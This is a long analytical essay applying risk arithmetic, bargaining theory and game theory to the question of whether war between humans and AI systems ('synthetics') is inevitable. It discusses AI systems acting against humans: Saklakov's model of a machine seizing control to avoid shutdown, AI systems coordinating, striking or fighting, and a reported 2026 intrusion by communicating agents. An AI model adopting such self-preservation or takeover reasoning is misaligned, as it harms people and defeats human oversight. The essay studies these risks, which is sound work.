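Some dangers do not accumulate over time. Anders Sandberg's *Survivorship curves and existential risk* distinguishes state risks, which last as long as a state of affairs does, from transition risks, which people face once as they pass from one state to another. The danger of war between organics and synthetics could be mostly a transition risk, concentrated in the years when synthetics first become strong enough to fight. A civilisation that survived a 10 per cent danger in those years would not have to face it again. The argument for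 inevitability depends on the danger being a state risk, and its defenders need to give a reason to think it is.

They also need unlimited time, which no real civilisation has. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural disasters such as asteroid strikes have a chance below 1 in 870,000 a year of wiping out humanity. Suppose the true figure is one in a million, and the chance of war with synthetics is a constant one in ten million a year. Natural disaster is then ten times as likely as war in any given year, and has a ten in eleven chance of ending organic life before any war breaks out. War therefore becomes almost certain over time only if its yearly chance is large compared with the chance of everything else that could end the coexistence.

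### The nuclear precedent

In 1960 the British novelist and former government scientist C. P. Snow made a similar argument about nuclear weapons. In his speech *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, he argued that if enough states make enough nuclear weapons, some of the weapons will blow up "through accident, or folly, or madness". People often quote him as having called nuclear war within a decade a "mathematical certainty", but in the speech he claimed "the certainty of statistical truth" only for such explosions, not for war.

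Snow also made his forecast conditional on the nuclear powers failing to agree to stop testing, the arms race speeding up and other countries joining in. In that case, he said, China and several other states would have bombs within six years at most, and some bombs would go off within ten. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all tests except those underground, so it is unfair to judge his forecast as if it were unconditional. But the arms race went on, China tested a bomb in 1964, and no nuclear weapon has exploded in war or by accident since Snow spoke.

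Snow's mistake was to predict an explosion within ten years. Multiplying small chances shows at most that one will happen eventually. To put a date on it, he needed an estimate of how often such weapons go off, and he gave none. The absence of nuclear war since then is only weak evidence against a moderate risk. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting from 1960 to 2026 without a nuclear war would have been about 52 per cent.

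The American political scientist Joseph Nye replied to Snow that the risk of war in one period depends on what happened in earlier ones. Earlier coin tosses don't affect later ones, but living through a nuclear crisis changes how people deal with the next. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line so that their leaders could communicate quickly in an emergency.

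Nye is right that crises are not like coin tosses, but that doesn't refute the argument, because the product formula already allows for years that affect one another. After a narrow escape, both sides might become more cautious, or they might decide that taking risks is safe. Even a lasting lesson may lower the hazard only once. If the direct line cut the yearly chance of war from 1 per cent to half a per cent and nothing improved after that, war would still be certain in unlimited time. Nye has to show that people will keep learning, and fast enough for the yearly hazards to have a finite sum.

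Nye also made an arithmetic error. He supposed a 1 per cent chance of war in every forty years and concluded that the chance would reach 99 per cent after 8,000 years. But 8,000 years contain 200 such periods, so the chance would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. It would reach 99 per cent after about 18,300 years. The correction helps Nye's argument, since war would take more than twice as long to become that likely.

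### Not knowing the hazard

Nobody knows how the hazard of war between organics and synthetics would change over time, so a reasonable person will give some credence, or degree of belief, to several possible paths. If the hazards on a path add up to infinity, peace has no chance of lasting forever. The credence that war will never come is therefore the credence that the hazards fall fast enough for their sum to be finite, multiplied by the chance of avoiding war if they do.

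Someone might be 60 per cent confident that the hazard will stay at 1 per cent a year forever, and 40 per cent confident that it will follow Garwin's path. A fixed hazard makes war certain eventually, but Garwin's path gives a 95.1 per cent chance of lasting peace, so this person should be about 38 per cent confident that war will never come. Calling war inevitable would ignore the 40 per cent. Averaging the two hazards into a single permanent rate would also be a mistake, because it would make war certain despite the person's serious doubts.

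The person should revise these proportions as years pass without war. A constant hazard of 1 per cent a year would probably have produced a war within a century, so after a hundred peaceful years the person's confidence in that hazard should fall from 60 to about 37 per cent, and after 500 to about 1 per cent. Their estimate of the chance of war in the following year should therefore drop steadily, even if nobody has done anything to make war less likely.

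Someone who believes that the hazard must be constant, and doubts only its size, should still expect war eventually, however long peace has lasted. If the hazard is either 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent a year, a long peace favours the smaller figure, but war is eventually certain at either rate. The probability a person assigns to permanent peace depends on how much credence they give to hazards that die away, and past peace does not settle that.

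### One civilisation or many

Snow's argument depends on the number of weapons and states as well as the number of years, and some versions of the claim about synthetics depend on the number of civilisations in the same way. Suppose that a hundred civilisations build synthetics, that each has a 5 per cent chance of ever going to war with them, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one civilisation has such a war is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent. The chance that all of them do is 0.05¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻¹³¹. On average, five of the hundred have one.

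The ordinary version of the argument takes the chance of a war somewhere in the galaxy and applies it to a single planet, so it puts the risk at 99.4 per cent when it should be 5 per cent. Adding more civilisations doesn't help the argument, because with an unlimited number of them it is certain that some have a war and also that some never do.

The figure of 99.4 per cent also depends on each civilisation's risk being independent of the others'. If the 5 per cent reflects uncertainty about some general fact, such as whether minds of a certain kind always turn on their makers, then either all of the civilisations will have a war or none will. The chance of a war somewhere is then no more than 5 per cent, however many civilisations there are. The peoples of Mass Effect are somewhere between these extremes, because they all build on technology the Reapers left for them.

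The number of civilisations in the galaxy matters more if a war can spread. One civilisation's victorious synthetics might attack its neighbours, as Saberhagen's Berserkers do, and humans would then have reason to worry about wars they didn't start. But this is different from claiming that organics and the synthetics they create must fight each other, because a civilisation whose organics and synthetics live in peace could still be attacked by another civilisation's synthetics.

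War can keep recurring without being the normal state of affairs. Suppose that a war breaks out in 0.5 per cent of peaceful years and that a war in progress has a 20 per cent chance of ending each year. Peace then lasts 200 years on average and war lasts five, so the two sides are at war only 2.4 per cent of the time. Over a long history, organics and synthetics would fight many wars, but most individuals with lifespans like ours would never see one.

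These figures assume that both sides survive every war. Sandberg's formula for survival under repeated disasters allows for wars that may be fatal. If disasters strike at a rate λ and each has a chance p of being fatal, the chance of surviving for a time t is e^(−pλt). If wars occur every 205 years on average and each has a one in ten chance of ending organic life, the average survival time for organic life is about 2,050 years.

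### Can the hazard fall for good?

Given this arithmetic, the inevitability argument depends on its premise that the risk of war persists. Philosophers and economists have debated a related question, whether the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes could fall permanently. If that total risk adds up to a finite amount over time, so does the part from a war that ends organic life, although smaller wars might still recur.

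The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations typically pass through a "time of perils", when they have learned how to destroy themselves but not yet how to avoid it. In his view, some perish, while others set limits on what they may do and survive. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, but believes that humanity can reach "existential security", in which the risk is low and stays low.

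The inevitability argument fails outright only if the risk of war keeps falling. If the risk stayed at 0.01 per cent a century, a civilisation would last a million years on average, but it would still eventually end.

David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, doubts that anyone has shown the risk will fall even to a low level. He points out that people who think the risk is high now usually blame new technology. Future technology will be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise. For long-term survival to be likely, the dangerous period must also be short. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the chance of survival is 64 per cent over two centuries but falls to 11 per cent over ten. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20 per cent daily chance of dying for a weekend with someone who faces it for a year. Later safety hardly matters to the second person, who would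 almost certainly die within the year.

Thorstad finds the appeal to growing wisdom thin on detail. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as unity and patience. Thorstad replies that some countries already contain more than 5 per cent of the world's people, so a united humanity would count at most twenty times as many lives as they do when deciding how much to spend on safety. That would be a large improvement, but he thinks the risk must fall much further. Voters may well also reject a government much more patient than they are.

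Thorstad also doubts that settling other planets would help in time. It would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in ten thousand over the next century. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligent machine that could take control of the Earth would fail to deal with a few colonists on Mars. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, since no attack could travel faster than light, but he notes that they are many millennia in the future.

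This objection carries less weight here than in Thorstad's argument. He asks whether reducing risk today is overwhelmingly valuable, which depends on whether safety will come soon. Over unlimited time, a delay of several millennia matters only because people have to survive it. Sandberg calculates that if the number of separate groups grows fast enough, there is a real chance that some survive indefinitely. His result fails if disasters grow with the population or strike many places at once, and hostile synthetics that could travel between the stars might cause both kinds of disaster. Spreading out would make any one war less likely to end organic life, but it would also create more places where a war could start.

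Age alone, though, is not a reason to expect a civilisation to become safer. Sandberg reports that species within a family tend to go extinct at a roughly constant rate, no matter how long they have lasted. For the foraminifera, a group of single-celled sea creatures, the chance of extinction seems to rise with age, from about 8 per cent per million years for young species to 17 per cent for species forty million years old. Other plankton data suggest that it falls slightly. If a civilisation's risk of extinction falls over time, it must be doing something that other species cannot do, such as noticing a danger and acting to reduce it.

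Economists have tried to show that civilisations will eventually lower their risk of catastrophe. In an early version of the theory, from 2020, Aschenbrenner argued that risk first rises and then falls as a society grows rich, because another car or holiday matters less to rich people and they have more to lose. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but objects that the danger in Aschenbrenner's model comes from consumption, while most people who fear catastrophe fear technology itself. He adds that technology meant to provide safety can create new dangers. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could steer one towards the Earth.

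Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model meets the first objection. Technology, A, sets the most that people could consume, but they may consume only a share x of that and give up the rest for safety. The hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, where β > α > 0, so better technology always raises the hazard if x is fixed. Since consumption C is A × x, the hazard is also proportional to C^β ÷ A^(β−α), so better technology lowers it if consumption stays the same.

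Suppose that α is 1 and β is 2, technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and consumption stays constant. The hazard then falls by about 2 per cent a year. If it starts at 1 per cent, the hazards for all future years add up to about 0.51, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is about 60 per cent. Consumption does not have to stay constant for lasting survival to be possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if the value of extra consumption drops steeply enough as people grow richer, the best policy lowers the hazard fast enough.

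They also warn that a society that freezes its technology at a dangerous level faces a constant hazard, which must eventually destroy it. Banning improvements to synthetics while keeping the existing ones could have the same result. Faster progress doesn't solve the problem either if it speeds up the dangers but not the safeguards. In one of their examples, a safeguard improves on a fixed schedule while technology grows, and speeding up only the technology turns a finite total risk into an infinite one.

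Thorstad's doubt about policy is harder to answer. The model has a single planner who chooses well. This planner may care little about the distant future, but it never has to persuade anyone else to share the cost of safety. In reality, every country benefits from safety whether or not it has paid, so each would rather let the others pay. Still, Thorstad's objections show only that nobody has proved the hazard will fall. Defenders of the inevitability argument need to show that it won't fall fast enough, and Thorstad doesn't try to show that.

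In a footnote, he also sets aside the case most relevant here. This is the suggestion, which he credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that artificial intelligence could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage its risks. If that entity were a synthetic, organics would depend for their safety on the party they had feared fighting, as they do in "The Evitable Conflict".

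If organics and synthetics remain separate powers, neither can lower the hazard just by consuming less and spending more on safety, because the other may see that spending as a threat. If organics fund the means to shut down or destroy synthetics, they might give the synthetics a reason to attack first. Spending on asteroid deflection doesn't have this problem, because asteroids can't respond to preparations against them.

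## Why two sides fight when a deal would cost both less

Organics might be able to negotiate with synthetics. If both sides saw that a war would ruin much of what they were fighting over, they could agree on a division beforehand and keep what the war would have destroyed. The political scientist James Fearon made the failure to reach such a deal the central puzzle about war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he argued that an explanation must show why the two sides missed a settlement that both would have preferred, as well as what each had to gain from fighting. Many earlier writers had explained wars by the gains alone.

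Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses a version of Fearon's model with simple arithmetic. Two parties, A and B, dispute a pot worth 1, which might be land, energy or computing power. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything with probability 1 − p, but the war destroys a fraction d of the pot. On average, then, war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. Both sides do better than war if A's share lies between

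p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

These peaceful divisions make up the bargaining range. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, war is worth 0.4 to each side, and any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 beats war for both. (The preprint of Goldstein's paper misprints the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which would leave no range at all in this example.)

The range is d wide whatever the odds. If A's chance of winning is 90 per cent, the range runs from 0.72 to 0.92. B then gets very little, but both sides still gain by avoiding war. Unequal power affects how much each side gets, but doesn't by itself give either a reason to fight.

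The model assumes that each side loses something it values by fighting, which may not be true of a Berserker. It also treats each side as a single decision-maker, but a deal that would help both populations might not help the people who decide. Fearon sets aside cases where leaders gain from a war while others suffer the losses, though he thinks such cases matter a great deal in practice. Goldstein worries that a government might blame AI systems for unemployment and then attack them to distract voters from its own failures.

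Some stakes also seem impossible to divide, but Powell shows that a lottery can always leave both sides better off than a war. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. AI Safety Book's *Conflict*, part of a textbook on the risks of AI, lists indivisible stakes among the factors that could lead humans and AI systems to fight. Control of an off-switch looks like an example, since either humans can shut a synthetic down or they can't. If each side has an even chance of winning the switch by force, both would do better to toss a coin for it, because they would have the same odds without the destruction of a war.

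The loser of the toss can still fight, so Powell treats indivisible stakes as a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to war but at least one can't trust the other to keep it. That leaves two general reasons why rational parties might fight. They may disagree about who would win or be unable to rely on each other's promises.

### Disagreeing about who would win

If war would destroy a fifth of the pot and each side puts its own chance of victory at 70 per cent, each values war at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the pot and won't accept less. Their demands add up to 1.12, which is more than the whole pot, so no deal is possible. At 60 per cent each, the two sides are still too optimistic, but their demands add up to 0.96, so a deal is possible. With these losses from war, a deal becomes impossible only when the two estimates add up to more than 125 per cent.

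Fearon argues that ignorance alone can't explain such a disagreement. Two fully rational parties with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so each must know something the other doesn't. They have a reason to share what they know, since a war would harm both of them. But each also has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, so neither can simply believe the other.

His example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not just announce this, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it. It also could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work.

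A synthetic could be in the same position. If it had found a flaw in the software that runs a country's power grid, it could prove its strength only by revealing the flaw, which humans would then repair. Humans with a hidden way to shut the synthetic down would have the same problem.

Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, calculate how such secrets affect the chance of war. Suppose that by fighting, each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the value of what they are fighting over, and that what each side secretly knows about its own strength could change the chance of victory by up to 40 percentage points. By their formula, war breaks out at least a quarter of the time, however the two sides negotiate and even if someone could enforce a treaty. If the secrets could change the chance of victory by no more than 20 points, a settlement exists that both sides will accept however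 strong they secretly are.

Secrets about how much each side minds fighting are less dangerous than secrets about strength. If both sides know the odds, a mediator can propose dividing what they dispute in proportion to their chances of winning, and both will prefer that to war. So in this model, organics who want to avoid war need to know what synthetics can do more than what synthetics want.

Goldstein argues that humans and AI would find it unusually hard to judge their chances of winning a war against each other. Tests of AI systems typically report the share of questions a system answers correctly, and nobody knows how to convert that score into a chance of winning a war. The two sides might fight over data and networks rather than territory, and they would have no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Germs and poison gas might not harm a machine. People also have little insight into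 how a trained system reaches its decisions, and it may behave in surprising ways outside the conditions in which it was tested. It may also make decisions in nanoseconds, and it is hard to tell how much of an advantage that would be.

None of this shows that the two sides would disagree about who would win. If they were equally uncertain, they might both settle on even odds and split what is at stake equally. Goldstein replies that humans and AI systems may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. He also expects many people to keep thinking of AI as a docile tool, and so to feel certain that humans would win. He adds that bluffing should work better when the facts are so unclear.

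Only the point about bluffing easily fits Goldstein's claim that war could come even if both sides played their best strategy. By Fearon's strict standard, prejudice and faulty reasoning are failures of rationality. They may well start wars, but experience can correct them, whereas both sides would still have an incentive to bluff however clever they became.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. This fits the risk premise, which treats the outbreak of war as a matter of chance, but it doesn't show that the chance stays the same from one dispute to the next.

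The danger from disagreement should shrink as the two sides get to know each other. Powell notes that in most civil wars, both sides know each other's strength fairly well after a few years. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, so something besides ignorance probably kept many of them going. Organics and synthetics would also learn each other's strength, but their knowledge would keep going out of date if the synthetics kept improving.

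Knowledge can also make war more likely. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as it grew more certain of his aims. Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities, research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. These should help both sides agree on each side's current chances of winning. But a reliable test might also show that synthetics would soon be much stronger, and humans might attack while their own chances were still good.

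### Promises that a stronger side would break

Such an attack can make sense even when both sides know all the facts. Suppose the pot renews every year, so there is always 1 to divide, and each side values next year's gains at 90 per cent of this year's. This 0.9 is the discount factor, and a higher one means more patience. All the pots together are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. War would destroy a fifth of this value, and the winner would keep the rest for good.

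Humans have an even chance of winning a war today, but they know that a power shift, a change in each side's chance of winning, will cut theirs to 10 per cent from next year. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 to them. To prevent a war, the synthetics can give them this year's entire pot, worth 1, and promise a share of later ones.

Humans have reason to doubt a very generous promise from the synthetics. From next year the synthetics could get 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 by fighting, so they would never settle for less. That would leave at most 2.8 for humans, which is worth 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.52 today. The best credible peace is therefore worth 3.52 to humans, which is less than the 4 they expect from attacking now, so they attack.

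Both sides would have preferred to share every pot equally forever, which would be worth 5 to each. That deal fails because the synthetics would have good reason to demand more next year, and nobody could stop them.

Humans would accept a smaller shift. If humans keep everything the two sides gain by not fighting after the shift, which is the most favourable case for peace, a deal can cover a sudden fall of up to about 33 points, from 50 per cent to about 17. If the synthetics keep that gain instead, peace is worth only 1.72 to humans in the original example, and a deal can cover a fall of only about 8 points.

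Patience makes a deal harder here, although it often helps people to cooperate. Before the shift, the synthetics can hand over no more than one year's pot, and patient humans care little about a single year compared with all the years to come. In the table, as before, the humans' chance of winning falls from 50 to 10 per cent and they keep all the later gains from peace. The last column gives the largest sudden fall from 50 per cent that a deal could make up for.

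| Discount factor | Fighting now | Best credible peace | Outcome | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.28 | Peace | Any |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2.12 | Peace | 44 points |
| 0.9 | 4 | 3.52 | War | 33 points |
| 0.99 | 40 | 28.72 | War | 26 points |

Powell shows that the limit approaches d ÷ (1 − d), which is 25 points here, when both sides are extremely patient. The limit would be close to that value if the synthetics expected to last for millennia and the organics cared about their distant descendants.

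The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose humans' chance of winning still fell from 50 to 10 per cent, but by 4 points a year over ten years. The synthetics could then keep the peace by giving humans about 69 per cent of the pot in the first year and slightly less each year, down to 40 per cent in the tenth. After that, humans would have no reason to fight as long as they received at least 8 per cent.

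On this theory, the side that is losing ground starts a preventive war, attacking to stop its rival from growing stronger. Samuel Butler's call to destroy the machines is closer to this than the robots' revolt in Čapek's play is. The quarians also acted preventively when they tried to shut down the geth. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that in Fearon's and Powell's models a rising state should avoid war, because peace allows it to keep growing. They see Germany and Japan in the Second World War as exceptions. Goldstein adds that a rising side might foresee a preventive attack and strike first.

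Power shifts give the persistence premise less support than they may seem to, because humans' chance of winning can't fall below zero. If only a sudden fall of more than 25 percentage points rules out a deal, there can be at most three such falls while power moves in one direction. If war would destroy only 1 per cent of the pot, a fall of just over one point would be enough, but there would still be fewer than a hundred of them. This danger could recur forever only if power kept swinging back and forth, perhaps because organics repeatedly caught up. A single rise of the synthetics, however steep, would be a transition risk in Sandberg's sense.

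### Deals that change the balance of power

Sometimes the deal itself would shift power. Goldstein gives two examples. A synthetic that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, and humans who grant synthetics a right to improve themselves become weaker in comparison. He sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited right to self-improvement allows a limited power shift.

Computing power raises the same problem, since synthetics might both want it and fight with it. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. Suppose that synthetics hold 10 per cent of the world's computing power, that each side would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the total by going to war, and that the winner would take all of it. The synthetics' chance of winning is 50 per cent plus 0.4 percentage points for each per cent they hold, or 54 per cent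 at present. Each concession would improve their chance of winning, so they would still prefer war until they held about 67 per cent. Humans would rather fight now than let them have more than 64 per cent, so no division satisfies both.

This trap depends on making the concession all at once. Baliga and Sjöström report Fearon's later result that a series of small, short-term deals can keep the peace if power grows smoothly with resources. Goldstein may therefore be too pessimistic about compromise. Humans could let AIs improve themselves a little at a time and ask for something in return at each step, as long as each improvement had a small, predictable effect.

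Goldstein doubts that the effects would be small or predictable. AI systems have improved steadily as developers trained them with more data and computing power, and businesses have strong financial reasons to continue. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as systems grew larger. If AI systems design their own successors, each improvement could speed up the next.

Progress since Goldstein published the paper in July 2025 supports the general worry. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person, had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months. But these figures come from tests on tasks, and nobody has converted them into a chance of winning a war.

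To slow the shift, Goldstein proposes limits on how fast AI capabilities may grow and on the use of AI to improve AI. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic head Dario Amodei called for AI companies to coordinate the pace of progress and admit outside evaluators. OpenAI head Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to set a pace, according to the news agency ANI. Slower progress would make the real shift more like the ten-year example above. But it would also require humans to solve a commitment problem among themselves, because companies and governments would have to trust one another not to race ahead.

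### Striking first and staying armed

Even when power is stable, peace can also be fragile if attacking first brings a large advantage. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. In his model, peace cannot sustain itself if attacking first, rather than being attacked first, raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of what they are fighting over. If war would cost each side a tenth of what is at stake, an advantage of just over 20 percentage points would be enough.

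Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often caused a war by itself. The European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914, even though their leaders thought striking first was a great advantage. He thinks such an advantage mainly makes other disputes harder to settle. It might do more harm between humans and synthetics if, for example, whoever moved first could disable the other within seconds. Goldstein also expects AI systems to force humans to make quick decisions, which tend to be worse.

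Mutual suspicion can make war certain even when the chance of facing an opponent set on attacking is close to zero. Baliga and Sjöström suppose that a few possible opponents would attack no matter what. Parties only slightly less willing to attack then do so too, for fear of facing one of them. This gives somewhat more peaceful parties a reason to attack, and the fear spreads. If nobody is peaceful enough to hold back regardless, everyone may end up attacking.

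A party can sometimes break this chain by visibly giving up the means to attack. This is risky because a true aggressor will exploit it, but the risk can be worth taking if aggressors are rare. A synthetic might do it by staying off the networks it would need for an attack, and humans by removing explosives from data centres.

Powell describes another cause of war, the expense of staying armed, which a war that eliminates the enemy might save the winner. This cause requires neither a surprise attack nor a change in power. Suppose that weapons use up 30 per cent of every year's pot, and that war would destroy 20 per cent of it but leave the winner with no need for weapons. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two sides together can expect 8 times one year's pot from war and 7 times from an armed peace. They would do better if they both disarmed, but neither can trust the other to do so.

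The cost of staying armed supports the persistence premise better than a single power shift does, because both sides keep paying it for as long as the armed peace lasts. A cheap armed peace may become expensive later, perhaps when someone invents a new weapon, but it could also become cheaper if defending a city or a data centre became much easier than attacking one.

### Keeping a war limited

Once a war has begun, the two sides can still reduce their losses by limiting it. Goldstein treats this as a coordination problem. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore does best by matching what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, holding back makes sense only if the other side is more likely than not to do the same.

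Enemies often find such limits without negotiating. They rely on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, conspicuous places to stop that each side expects the other to recognise. A coastline can serve as one, as can the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons or between soldiers and civilians. Many of these limits work because they are symmetrical, so an army that spares enemy civilians may hope the enemy will spare its own.

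Goldstein thinks humans and AI would lack this symmetry. There may be no AI civilians for humans to offer to spare. AI systems might hold no territory, and the data centres they run on may be inside human cities, so attacking them could kill many people. Biological weapons that would be terrible for humans might not affect AI systems at all. Without matching losses, it is hard to apply even the simple rule of treating others as they have treated you.

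Fearon, by contrast, finds it far-fetched that a few parties would fail to reach the better outcome if coordination were their only problem, because they could talk. In Goldstein's example, however, a promise of restraint would not be credible. Even a side that intends to fight without limits gains if its enemy holds back, getting 0.3 instead of 0.1. A side would therefore promise restraint whether or not it meant it, and its enemy would know this.

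Humans and synthetics may have more in common than Goldstein allows. Both need electricity and rely on many of the same power stations. Both would suffer if the grid collapsed, so sparing it could serve as a focal point. This would be less true if the synthetics had their own power supply.

Where no focal point exists, Goldstein suggests creating one. Humans could give AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, so that a war might stop at its border. Humans could also clearly separate civilian from military AI systems, or publish a list that matches each human city with a computing centre. Both sides would then know what they stood to lose by attacking a city. These measures mainly concern the finality premise, because they might keep a war from becoming one of extermination even if they don't prevent it.

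### Whether there would be two sides to bargain

This assumes two parties able to make a deal. AI systems may never act as a single group, and humans may not either. Some AI systems could side with one government against another, or with humans against other AI systems. About two in five of the agents that had found a way to communicate took no part in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face.

Goldstein replies that AI systems could learn to act together in stages. They might begin by going on strike against the companies that use them, then pool money for shared projects and later organise their own protection. They could also fight a civil war inside a weak state without founding a government. To make coordination harder, he suggests building AI systems that think in very different ways. This conflicts with his proposal to make them reason more like humans, since systems that all reason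 like humans would presumably also reason like one another.

Divisions within each side might make a general war less likely, but they would also make peace harder to secure. A few thousand synthetics that rejected a settlement could break it even if millions accepted it, and humans might not know whom to blame. A human faction could do the same damage by attacking synthetics that its government had promised to leave alone.

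A more hopeful objection is that humans can inspect AI systems far more closely than states can inspect each other. A developer can copy a model and test how it behaves in many simulated conflicts, which no state can do with an enemy general. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AI systems might make commitments that humans can't, and that tools for examining the systems' inner workings could help to verify those commitments. The paper is about bargains between AI systems, but the idea would matter even more for a power shift between synthetics and humans. If the synthetics could prove that they would keep sharing the pot equally after they became stronger, humans in the earlier example would expect 5 from peace and 4 from war.

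Such a proof is probably a long way off, as the doubts about the Hugging Face investigation suggest. A synthetic that can rewrite itself or build successors would also have to bind its later versions and those successors. And inspection works in only one direction, so synthetics that agreed to an off-switch would have to rely on the promises of human governments, which can't open their leaders' minds to inspection or easily bind future leaders.

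Bargaining may also be irrelevant if synthetics become too strong. Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power, because much weaker ones would pose little threat and much stronger ones would have no more need to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. The period of roughly equal power could be short, and if AI capabilities rise fast enough to pass through it in a few years, the sudden shift in power would make a deal hardest to keep.

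A bargaining range exists even when one side is much stronger, but a deal within it may give the weaker side little. If synthetics had a 99 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy 1 per cent of the pot, humans could expect between about 1 and 2 per cent of the pot in any deal. By fighting instead, the synthetics would lose on average at most about 1 per cent of the pot compared with a deal, so a slight misjudgement or a small grudge might be enough to start a war.

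## What can keep unlike parties at peace

A deal that both sides prefer to war also needs to be stable. A peace is stable if neither side would gain by breaking it and if it recovers from small shocks, such as a false alarm or an attack by a few individuals acting on their own. A large enough shock can still end a stable peace, and given unlimited time one will, unless something removes that risk or keeps lowering it fast enough.

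### Greed and fear

In a game called the prisoner's dilemma, two parties each choose whether to attack or keep the peace, without knowing what the other will do. A party that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5 points and its victim gets none. If both keep the peace, each gets 3, and if both attack, each gets 1. Attacking earns more points whatever the other side does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Two rational parties who play once will both attack, though both would have been better off at peace.

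Swapping the 5 and the 3 produces an assurance game, in which each side attacks only if it expects an attack.

| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 3 each | 5 each |
| One attacks a peaceful opponent | 5 for the attacker, 0 for the victim | 3 for the attacker, 0 for the victim |
| Both attack | 1 each | 1 each |

An outcome is an equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone. War is the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the assurance game both war and peace are equilibria, and which one results depends on what each side expects of the other. If q is the chance that the other side will be peaceful, keeping the peace is worth 5q on average and attacking is worth 3q + (1 − q), so peace is the better choice if q is above one third.

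*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) separates two motives for attacking. Greed is the hope of getting more than peace would bring, and fear is the worry that the other side will attack first. The prisoner's dilemma contains both motives, but the assurance game contains only fear. Baumann also ran simulations in which a planning program used rewards and punishments to teach simple learning agents to cooperate. When he switched the planner off after 4,000 episodes, the agents kept cooperating in some games but needed continuing help in others. An assurance game ought to be one of the easier cases, because once both sides expect peace, neither has a reason to attack.

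Whether organics and synthetics could stay at peace depends heavily on which strategic game they would be playing. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, links their situation to the prisoner's dilemma. He argues that most writers on AI risk have worried about a machine that carries out its orders disastrously, and have neglected one that comes to see humans as a threat to its existence and deliberately tries to eliminate them. If each side could destroy the other, the result could be all-out war. He concludes, there and in a 2025 journal article with the same title, that trying to keep AI under control might cause the catastrophe it is supposed to prevent.

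However, the motive Totschnig describes is fear, which is just as strong in an assurance game. Humans might reach the peaceful equilibrium by giving up some of their control if fear is the machine's only motive. But if the machine would also gain by getting rid of harmless humans, giving up control would only make it easier for the machine to attack.

### A machine that might be switched off

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when a machine would choose to fight. His machine earns a reward of 1 in every period in which it runs, and in each period there is a chance p that humans will switch it off for good. It can instead seize control, which costs it C as well as that period's reward but ends the danger. If its discount factor is γ, staying peaceful is worth

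1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − p))

and seizing control is worth

γ ÷ (1 − γ) − C

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown in each period, peace is worth 50.25 periods' reward to the machine and control is worth 99 − C, where C is what it loses by fighting. The machine will fight unless C is at least 48.75.

Saklakov then lets humans choose between trusting the machine and shutting it down first. He concludes that peace is possible if the machine would lose something by fighting, but that otherwise no stable peaceful equilibrium exists, because humans will foresee the attack and strike first. If the machine would neither gain nor lose, peace still counts as an equilibrium by the usual definition, but the slightest change in the machine's favour would end it. His preferred remedy is alignment, which in the model makes C so large that fighting is never worthwhile for the machine.

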